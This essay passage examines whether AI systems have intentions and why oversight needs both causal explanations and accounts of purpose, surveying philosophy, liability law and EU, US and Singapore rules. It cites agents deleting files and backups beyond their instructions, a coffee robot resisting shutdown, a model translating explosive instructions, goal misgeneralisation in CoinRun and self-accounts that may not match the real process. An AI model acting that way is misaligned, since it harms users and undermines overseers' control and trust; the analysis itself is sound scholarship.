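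In deliberate misuse, the user intends the harm. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. It did so, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. The request was only for a translation, and a bomb-disposal trainee and a bomber could send the same words. A full record of the instruction would therefore show what the user asked for but not the user's purpose.

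Real incidents can be hard to classify in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Neither the professor's instruction nor any plausible designed purpose called for these deletions. The agent afterwards blamed its own "carelessness". Taken literally, this would mean that its goal matched the instruction but it did the work badly, which would make the case more like the burst brake line than CoinRun. However, the apology has the same weakness as the PocketOS agent's account of itself, and the word "carelessness" implies a person who could have paid attention.

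### Whether a machine can have intentions

Some writers think such words never apply to machines literally. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It considers a theory that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and those things. Even if the theory is right, it leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally, such as deleting a backup.

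The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances that a person can take to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, one predicts it from the system's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will work as its designer planned. From the intentional stance, one attributes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to act sensibly given both. A good opponent of a chess computer predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see a threat to its queen, rather than by calculating its voltages.

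Each stance suits different failures. The physical stance explains the burst brake line. The design stance would have led an observer to expect the CoastRunners boat to race. An observer who took the intentional stance and attributed a desire for points to the boat could have predicted the circling. The design stance is often the weakest for trained networks, because nobody planned their parts.

On Dennett's account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this as a practical test but reports that it is hard to apply to language models. A small change in context can alter what a model appears to believe, and a model may treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. As a result, attributing a belief to a model may predict its behavior on one prompt but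 not on another.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher, set a stricter requirement by tying intention to planning. As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises his view, an agent with an intention must work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque condensed this into "choice with commitment". An AI agent that writes a list of steps, drops those that clash and checks its progress does something similar, at least while the task lasts. The CoinRun agent, which turns each screen image into a move, has nothing that resembles a plan.

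Other definitions require less. Antony Duff's legal definition requires that someone wants a result, believes that an act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that this involves no planning, so an agent like CoinRun's might qualify if its reward is treated as desire. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since such an agent has no model of what its actions lead to.

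On a more modest view, talk of machine intention is only a useful description. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define intentionality as a profile of behaviour and set aside consciousness. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores. Developers could then lower the score by, for instance, limiting the system's memory. The proposal is untested, and an average can hide a low score on one property. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest of five levels, even though it could not anticipate consequences. The score would also show only how much a system behaves like something with intentions, not what it intended by a particular act.

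A drawback of the useful-description view is that people forget it is only a description. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as an instinct triggered by conversation, and argues that it misleads users about language models. For example, a user who gets an apology from an agent may assume that it has learned a lesson.

Suppose that two attributions, such as "it wanted to free space" and "it wanted to follow the instruction", predict an agent's behaviour equally well in every situation anyone can arrange. Someone with the modest view, that intention-talk is only a tool for prediction, has no further fact to look for, while someone with the more literal view, that goals are real states of a network, will want to look inside it. Prediction is usually enough for deciding what to repair, since that decision depends on what the agent is likely to do next.

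### Intended effects and foreseen side effects

Bratman's account also allows an agent to expect a side effect without intending it, which matters a great deal after an accident. Logicians have found this distinction hard to formalize. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes how formal systems tend to treat the side effects of an agent's plan as intended.

One solution is to ask what the agent would have done if the effect had been certain anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent has beliefs about what causes what, expressed as probabilities, and a utility, a number for how good each outcome is by its own lights. It picks the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified form, an agent that does a, when it could have done b, intends to affect a set of things O if

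U(a) ≤ U(b, with O fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller part of O passes the same test. U is expected utility. The inequality holds when, with O already secured, b is at least as good as a, so that the agent has no remaining reason to prefer a. An item also counts as intended if it belongs to a larger set that passes in this way, which allows for agents that act for several reasons at once.

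Suppose a user tells an agent that manages an office building to cut the electricity bill. The agent switches off the car-park lights at night, knowing that this will blind the security cameras there. It values the saving at 10 and the loss of the cameras at −2, so switching off the lights is worth 8 to it and leaving them on is worth 0. A second agent also switches off the lights, but it values the saving at 0 and blinding the cameras at 8.

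| | Lights off | Lights on | Lights on, saving guaranteed | Lights on, cameras blind anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants the saving | 8 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Agent that wants the cameras blind | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If the saving were guaranteed, the agent whose goal is the saving would leave the lights on, because 10 is more than 8. It therefore intended the saving. If the cameras were going to be blind anyway, it would still switch the lights off, so their loss was a side effect that it foresaw and accepted. The verdicts are reversed for the other agent, even though the two agents' logs could be identical.

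The means to a goal count as intended, as does the goal itself. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that gets beans, runs the coffee machine and resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. The robot intends all of these steps, since it would skip any that were sure to happen anyway. Their definition does not cover side effects that are almost certain but unwanted, which some legal definitions treat as indirectly intended.

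The formal verdicts on intention depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. Two investigators could therefore agree on the facts and the definition and still disagree about what the bystander intended.

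Which results count as intended also depends on the alternatives considered. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

Ward and colleagues build on this definition but correct Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's added condition that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. The condition correctly implies that a surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death, even though the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived. But it fails for a program that recommends videos and earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet under this condition sleeping viewers are the only ones it intends to keep watching.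 For Ward and colleagues, an agent intends a result if some alternative to what it did would have been just as good had the result been guaranteed in the circumstances where the agent brought it about. It follows that an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

They also offer a version of the definition for observers who do not know an agent's utility. The observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. This version matches the original definition if the agent always chooses the best action, however its surroundings change, and switches only when it gains by doing so. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin right in front of the original CoinRun agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so by this test getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

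*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause it. Collecting the coin was intentional by that standard, because the developers built the agent to do so. Both verdicts are reasonable, but one concerns the designed purpose and the other the system's goal. Readers can't tell which is meant if a report only calls the outcome "intentional".

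The translation of the C-4 recipe shows how the behavioural test can mislead. When Ward and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused to translate. Its behaviour changed once the user supposedly had this knowledge anyway, so the test, applied literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the new sentence named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised the recipe from the start, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence was supposed to change only what the user knew, but it may also have changed what GPT-4 recognised or which aim it put first.

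## Why oversight needs both answers, and what current rules ask for

A firm that puts an AI agent to work has to authorise it, watch it, correct it and answer for what it does. The argument that this takes both an explanation and an interpretation has four steps:

1. Repairing a system, or establishing what caused a loss, requires an account of how the system produced its behaviour.
2. Judging whether someone was at fault, whether an action stayed within the authority given, and what the system is likely to do next requires an account of what the action was for.
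3. Neither account supplies the other. A complete log of the deleted backups, for example, left three readings of the deletion open.
4. Oversight includes all of these tasks, so it requires both accounts.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Some lawyers doubt that anyone needs to ask what a machine was trying to do, and others think that good test results or a duty to pay for damage would make both questions unnecessary.

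### Repair and causal responsibility

Engineers could trace exactly why the first Ariane 5 rocket failed. According to *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020), a software routine crashed 37 seconds after launch in June 1996, when it tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The routine was running on a standby unit, but the active unit was doing the same calculation and crashed almost at once. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real drift off course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, the air tore off its boosters, and its self-destruct mechanism fired. Direct losses came to about $370 million.

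With that account, an engineer can repair the conversion. But the routine's only purpose was to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, and engineers had left it running after liftoff in case the launch was briefly delayed. Switching it off at liftoff would have saved the rocket even with the faulty conversion. Asking what the code was for therefore leads to a second repair that the chain of causes alone does not suggest.

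The explanation also did not settle who should answer for the loss. The inquiry board spread responsibility across several groups, including programmers, designers and test engineers. Many of these people could have exposed the fault, but none did. Kroll argues that holding people accountable requires records that connect them causally or morally to the outcome. An explanation can supply the causal connection, but the moral one depends on what people knew and what they were trying to do.

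Driverless cars raise the same two issues. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a collision in October 2023 after which a car run by Cruise dragged a trapped pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the person, but its software classed the event as a side collision and began the standard manoeuvre of pulling over. The repair had to start with the wrong classification and the designers' assumption that pulling over is safe after a crash. Searching the software for a reckless goal would have been a waste of time, because the manoeuvre was intended for safety.

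### Fault, authority and likely conduct

Criminal law grades many acts by the state of mind behind them. A prosecutor must usually prove intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as a wrongful act. If the employee had deliberately worded the request so that the agent would destroy the firm's backups, the log might look just like the log of an honest mistake, but the employee's legal position would be very different.

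What an agent is authorized to do also depends on the purpose of its instructions, because no instruction lists everything it permits. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a rule from American agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). An agent's understanding of the principal's objectives is reasonable if it fits what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer. By that standard, a request to remove "files nobody uses" probably does not extend to the only backups, even if nobody has opened them for months. Deciding this requires knowing what the request was meant to achieve as well as how it was worded.

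An account of purpose also helps with prediction, since an explanation of one deletion covers only the conditions on that day.

An interpretation is less necessary for predicting a system's behaviour than for judging fault. Someone with a complete explanation of a network, covering every possible input, could predict its behaviour without mentioning goals. The reason to ask about goals is practical, since no one has such an explanation of a large model, and a firm deciding whether to restart an agent cannot wait for one.

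### How opaque systems defeat legal tests

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that AI could undermine two of the most common tests in American law: whether a person intended something, and whether their conduct caused the harm. Both tests rely on evidence of human behaviour. Lawyers can question a person, read their emails and draw inferences from how people usually act. A trained network leaves no such evidence, and its designer may not know what it will do.

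He distinguished "weak" black boxes, where an expert can roughly rank the inputs by importance, from "strong" ones, where no such ranking is possible.

His main example is an invented trading program. Its designer gives it stock prices, news feeds, a Twitter account and one goal, to maximise profit. It learns to place orders and quickly withdraw some of them. It also learns to repost news articles around the time of its trades, though the designer cannot tell what the reposts contribute. One day a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, and the program makes money. Investors sue, alleging that it manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false statements.

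The investors must prove that someone intended to deceive or manipulate. The designer can truthfully reply that he set only a lawful goal and that the reposts surprised him. He could have prohibited such conduct, but failing to do so likely counts as negligence, which is not enough for fraud.

Bathaee contrasts this with the case of Michael Coscia, a trader convicted of "spoofing", or placing orders to move the price while planning to cancel them. Coscia's program followed fixed rules written by a programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The court could infer the program's purpose from Coscia's own. Nobody could give such testimony about a strategy that a network learned in training.

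Discrimination claims face a related obstacle because, under the US Constitution, someone who challenges a neutral-looking government practice must show discriminatory intent as well as unequal effects. Bathaee imagines a judge who relies on a program trained on past sentencing decisions. If those decisions were biased and postcodes correlate with race, the program may reproduce the bias by using postcodes. Because the judge has no discriminatory intent and the program has none that a court would recognise, the claim fails before an expert examines anything.

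Proving causation requires different evidence. Suppose an investment fund's program buys shares in a company that lied about a research project. To win a fraud case, the fund must show that it relied on the lie. It may be able to prove that the program received figures that depended on the project, but the program may have given them no weight. If the fund kept a copy of the program as it was on the day of the purchase, an expert could change the figures and see whether the decision changed. Bathaee thinks proof would be almost impossible without that copy, or if the program were a strong black box.

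An expert's experiment with the saved copy could establish reliance without showing what the trading program's designer intended. An email in which the designer asked for a way to pump the market would be strong evidence of intent, but it would not show that the program's orders caused that day's crash. A court would need both kinds of evidence, and either can be unavailable when the system is opaque.

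The tests do overlap in one place. Courts limit liability for negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Bathaee notes that this resembles asking whether someone intended an effect. He concludes that if the creator of an AI system cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either. That goes too far, because according to the legal treatise he cites, the defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred. Anyone who connects a profit-seeking program to a social media account, with no limits on what it posts, can foresee that it might move prices with misleading posts, even if nobody could predict which ones.

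His remedy is a sliding scale. When a person uses AI as an aid, courts would look at that person's intent, and could treat blind reliance on a system the person cannot understand as evidence of wilful blindness. When the system acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what constraints its creators or users had placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. Courts already ask similar questions about the people in charge when an employer hires or supervises someone badly.

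### Explanation as a duty of those who govern

Courts become involved after a loss, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a reason to demand explanations even if nothing has gone wrong. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Governments use AI to allocate welfare, and social media companies use it to decide which posts people see. He considers this a form of governing, which he defines as choosing, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions.

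Power of this kind is in tension with individual liberty, equal standing between people and a community's control over its own affairs. It can still be permissible, but only if the right body exercises it through proper procedures. Lazar adds a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those conditions hold. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions. Lazar holds that the powerful owe these explanations to the whole community, not only to the person whose application they refused.

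The scale of automated decisions makes this more pressing. COMPAS, a program that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States, is secret and proprietary. The company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. Nobody outside the legislative and judicial process used to have that much influence.

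For Lazar, an explanation can describe causes, such as the procedure officials followed, or give somebody's reasons for acting. His publicity requirement seems to need both. Suppose a welfare office shows that a claimant's address lowered their score. The public would know how the decision came about, but not whether the office was pursuing a lawful aim. If the office published only its aim, nobody could tell whether the program had served it.

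American courts have faced part of this problem. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a 2017 case in which Houston teachers could lose their jobs over scores from a secret algorithm. A federal court concluded that the teachers had no meaningful opportunity to verify the scores. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing, provided they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat its score as decisive.

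Lazar's argument applies to institutions that govern, so it does not require a company to explain to the public why an agent tidied the company's own disk, though the company may have its own reasons to find out.

### Judging people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin would drop the question of what an AI system intended. They argue that today's AI agents do not have intentions the way humans do, so a law that makes liability depend on intention might leave the use of AI free of any liability. They propose treating AI programs as risky agents that act for people, and holding those people to objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind.

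In many areas, the law already applies standards that don't depend on what a person actually intended. A careless driver is liable for failing to act as a reasonable person would, whatever the driver was thinking. In contract law, a party's intention is whatever a reasonable observer would take it to be. Where a rule requires intention, Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also stop people from lowering their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine. A company that uses AI to do a trustee's work would owe clients the same high standard as a human trustee.

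They have a good answer to the worry that this is unfair. Courts sometimes require proof of a guilty mind because a stricter rule would deter people from lawful conduct, especially speech. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

However, their proposal removes only the machine's intentions from consideration, so a court still has to establish what the user wanted. In their defamation example, someone who designs a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with "actual malice", the state of mind that US law requires in such cases.

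Objective standards also depend on facts about the system. Ayres and Balkin note that one company may train a model, a second adapt it, and a third offer it to the public, and that each owes a duty that fits its role. Deciding which company failed in its duty requires explaining where the harm arose.

An interpretation can matter too, because reasonable care depends on risk. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which Mukherjee and Chang also use, treats the omission of a precaution as a breach of duty if

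B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that making the storage agent ask before each deletion would cost the firm $3,000 a year in staff time, and that losing the backups would cost $400,000. If the agent mistook the backups for copies, and the firm has since labelled them, the chance of another such loss might be 0.5% a year. P × L is then $2,000, which is less than the cost of the confirmation step, so the firm can reasonably do without it. If training gave the agent a tendency to delete whatever is largest, the chance might be 5%. P × L is then $20,000, and omitting the step would be negligent. These figures are invented, but after a single incident, a realistic estimate of P would also depend largely on what the agent was doing.

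The presumption of intent has a similar limit. A court that presumes the agent intended to destroy the backups can assign the cost, which may be all it needs to do. But the presumption would not help a regulator decide whether to recall the model, because it is the same under all three readings.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that holding people liable is not enough, because AI agents make decisions that no person reviews and pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. If an agent can advance its goal by secretly doing harm, the threat of a lawsuit against its owner will not always prevent that harm. Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on AI systems directly, for example by confiscating their funds. This requires AI systems to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

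A sanction of this kind works only if it hinders the goal of the agent that did the harm. In one imagined case, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. Swarms of agents from several companies work on the problem, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The law would have to connect each action to a responsible person and tell the agents apart by their goals.

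To do this, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, those in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to behave, over time, like a single actor with consistent aims. Courts would not have to find out what those aims were, because a fine would reduce the resources available for any of them. The proposal is untested and assumes that agents will guard their resources sensibly. The CoinRun agent, which kept running past its coin, shows that a skilled system may pursue a goal that a fine would not affect.

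### Paying for outcomes and testing performance

Strict liability goes further than a standard of reasonable care, because whoever makes or uses the system pays for the damage however careful they were. A victim would not have to prove intent or negligence.

Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule. It is supposed to encourage developers to take precautions and buy insurance, but he argues that they can do neither if they cannot predict a system's effects. He also expects it to favour large companies that can survive an unpredictable bill, though he accepts that it may suit the most dangerous uses. He is only partly right about precautions, because a developer can limit an agent's permissions without knowing what it will do, or decide not to release it.

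A better reply is that strict liability leaves much unresolved. A claimant must still show which system caused the harm, which could be difficult in a case like that of the home network. According to Mukherjee and Chang, US courts have also often refused to treat software as a "product" under strict liability, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed. And paying for one loss doesn't show the developer what to repair or other customers whether their copies will do the same.

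Performance testing is meant to prevent the loss in the first place. On this view, a system that does well enough in trials can be used without anyone understanding it. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt argues that knowing how a model works may be irrelevant if errors have little impact or if predictive performance is the sole concern, but that in many other cases a reliable prediction is not enough to solve the problem.

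Tests cover only the conditions that testers think of. The CoinRun agents, for example, did well until somebody moved the coin. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives the example of a lending model that might predict well by learning that well-dressed people tend to repay. But good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who learned this could dress up. A reviewer who knows what the score depends on and what it is supposed to measure can reject the model before that happens.

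Testing is still essential, and it is probably enough for a system that sorts holiday photographs. The other two kinds of evidence matter more when an error would be more serious and when the job differs more from the test.

### Whether human decisions are any clearer

Another objection is that the demand unfairly holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Banks employ loan officers without being able to inspect their brains. Kroll himself observes that people do not know exactly how humans make decisions, and he thinks an outline of how a system interacts with the world may often do just as well for software.

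Bathaee answers that the law has other ways to learn about people. Lawyers can cross-examine them, and courts have rules of thumb about behaviour. For example, a defendant who threatens a witness probably knows he is guilty. These rules rest on long experience of how people act, and there is no comparable experience with trained networks.

Part of this answer is out of date, because Bathaee assumed in 2018 that an AI system could not communicate its reasons. Agents in 2026 readily give reasons, as the PocketOS agent did. The difficulty now is telling whether those reasons are true, and the rules of thumb that help a jury judge a human witness may mislead it when it judges an agent's explanation.

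In some respects a machine is easier to examine than a person. An investigator can run a saved copy a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with a loan officer. The comparison with humans is therefore a reason to require different evidence about machines, not less, and to require people to preserve it.

### Kroll's answer to claims of inscrutability

Kroll thinks the discussion concedes too much to people who call their systems black boxes. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who chose to build or use it must have judged it fit for some purpose, even if only informally, and can state their grounds. He calls it "malpractice" if a system's controllers had no adequate grounds for that judgment.

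He describes two ways to understand a system without following every calculation. One is to examine its design: what it is for, who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to measure what it does by comparing inputs, outputs and consequences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS from the outside and found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, a disparity nobody had previously observed.

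Kroll also objects to treating the effects of software as unforeseeable, like the weather. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but they must meet a standard of practice. A developer who does not know what a system will do can still test it, limit it and consult people who understand the setting. Journalists, for instance, might have predicted the spread of fake news on social media more easily than the programmers.

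Kroll's argument works best for the designed purpose. Whoever deployed a system must have had a purpose, so a regulator can always demand to know what it was and why the system seemed suitable. The argument works less well for a goal the system learned in training. The people who built the CoinRun agent could have kept flawless records of what they wanted and why they expected to get it, but those records would not have described the goal the agent learned. Only Kroll's second method, measurement, could have revealed the difference, and only if someone had tested the agent with the coin in a different place.

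He is also sceptical of a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Such explanations tend to describe the mechanism narrowly, may sound plausible when the output is wrong, and do not reveal unfairness between groups. He would rather require organisations to publish their assumptions and their reasons for thinking a system is adequate. European law has nevertheless adopted such individual rights.

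### Goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent

Mukherjee and Chang try to keep the legal concept of intent without crediting a machine with a mind. Their proposal, "Operational Agency", uses three features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it:

- Its goal-directedness stands in for intent. A court would look at the reward, at any other objective that the developers wrote into the system, and at the examples they used to adjust it.
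- Its ability to predict stands in for foresight. If the system's own logs flagged a risk, the developer could not claim that the risk was unforeseeable.
- Its safeguards show how much care the developers took.

The proposal also includes a causal diagram of how developers, users and AI agents influenced one another. In its main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and no one can sue the agents. A court would therefore ask what the developers had built the agent to pursue. If its reward favoured getting around copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A vaguer objective, such as maximising user engagement "at all costs", might suggest recklessness or negligence.

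Operational Agency compares an AI system's objective to corporate policy, from which courts already infer what a company intended. The comparison is useful, but a reward can be a poor record of what its designers wanted, as with the CoastRunners boat, or of what the system learned, as in CoinRun. Operational Agency is therefore better suited to tracing human fault, its stated purpose, than to establishing a system's own goal. Even for human fault, a court should compare the reward with other records from the time.

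Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a related approach in *The Phantom Agent*. Courts would weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal doctrine. Like Mukherjee and Chang, Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, so the assessment covers the system's behaviour as well as its design.

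### What European rules ask for

Lawmakers have not adopted either proposal. Existing rules mostly require information about what a system did, how it reached a decision, or what its maker built it for.

Article 3(12) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An inspector can therefore establish the purpose from these documents. But the provider writes them, so it largely sets the standard by which others will judge the system.

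The Act reserves many of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit scoring. For these systems, three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires automatic logs over the system's lifetime. It asks what happened, in enough detail for the intended purpose.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose and, where applicable, give information that helps to explain the output.
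- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

Articles 13 and 14 come close to NIST's sense of interpretation, since they concern what an output means to someone who has to act on it. Article 86 lets someone whom a decision significantly harms ask the organisation that made it what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. That is mainly a request for an explanation, and the organisation could answer it without saying what the system was for.

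Most of these duties are not yet in force. The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed Articles 12 to 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 86 appears to fall outside the postponement, but it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and the EU also delayed the rules that classify those systems. An office agent that deletes a firm's backups would probably not count as high-risk.

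The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and to information about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit inadequate.

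The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

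This demands a fairly exact explanation, since "actually applied" rules out a plausible story about some other process. The part about significance and consequences is closer to interpretation, because it concerns what the decision means for the person. Article 15(1)(a) also lets people ask for the purposes for which an organisation processes their data. These are the organisation's purposes, which may differ from any goals the software has learned.

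### Credit notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

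Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must disclose a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The notice therefore names causes without giving a purpose or justification. It helps people find errors in their records, but somebody who reads "length of residence" may not learn whether they had moved too often or what the lender thought this showed.

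### Guidance on agents

None of these laws is mainly about agents that take many steps by themselves. In May 2026 researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety, and the consensus they published in July includes voluntary guidance on agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

The guidance treats auditability and legibility as separate principles. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions afterwards, and legible if people can understand them. A log of 10,000 commands might make an agent auditable but not legible. For auditability, developers should record the agent's inputs, tool use and outputs, as well as how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. For legibility, they should turn these records into an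 account that a reviewer can follow.

A record of rejected plans could help an investigator interpret the deletion of the backups. If the agent had considered looking for a second copy and dropped the idea to save time, that would be evidence against an honest mistake. But such records show how the agent described its goal, and the guidance itself cites research in which a model's written reasoning did not always match the process that produced its answer.

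| Rule | What the system did, or how | Designed purpose | System's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(12) | Not asked | The provider's stated use | Not asked |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs of events | Determines how much to log | Not asked |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that helps explain the output | In the instructions | Not asked |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limits | The use that oversight must make safe | Not asked |
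| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not asked | Not asked |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles applied | Covered by 15(1)(a), as the organisation's purposes | Not asked |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusal | Not asked | Not asked |
| Singapore guidance | Actions, tool use and plans | Set by whoever configures the agent | Only as it appears in recorded plans |

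The last column is nearly empty. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. It lists a tendency to pursue goals, and to resist having them changed, among the traits that providers of the most advanced models should consider when they assess risks. But this concerns a model's general tendencies, and does not require anyone to find out what an agent was pursuing when it took a particular action.

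The measures in the Singapore guidance address agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. The guidance acknowledges a broader risk, that agents may work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing the wrong goals, but does not cover it.

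## Reconstructing what a system did

Government rules so far mostly require record-keeping, and any account of an incident has to start from the records. To find out what an autonomous system did, an investigator must gather records of what it received, computed and sent out, put them in order, and check them against each other. If the records are good enough, the investigator can then rerun the system and find out what would have changed the result.

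### What to record

The log of the deleted backups shows every command the agent issued. To find out how the agent arrived at those commands, an investigator would also need:

- the employee's message, the standing instructions and the folder listings that came back to the agent, since without the listings nobody can tell whether the backups carried a label at the time
- the exact version of the model and its settings, because a provider may update a model and keep its name
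- anything the agent had stored from earlier sessions
- any approvals, including who gave them, when, and what the screen showed that person

In *Explainability*, written as guidance for a University of York programme, Omeiza and Kunze likewise ask for an account of what a driverless car saw, planned and did. They also cite a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that cars store key data from before, during and after an accident.

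Ordinary vehicle event recorders capture little of what an automated car did. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's standard Volvo recorders. They held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Such recorders can show a car's speed, but not what its driving software had detected. Uber's own equipment had recorded the whole 39-minute drive, including the software's decisions.

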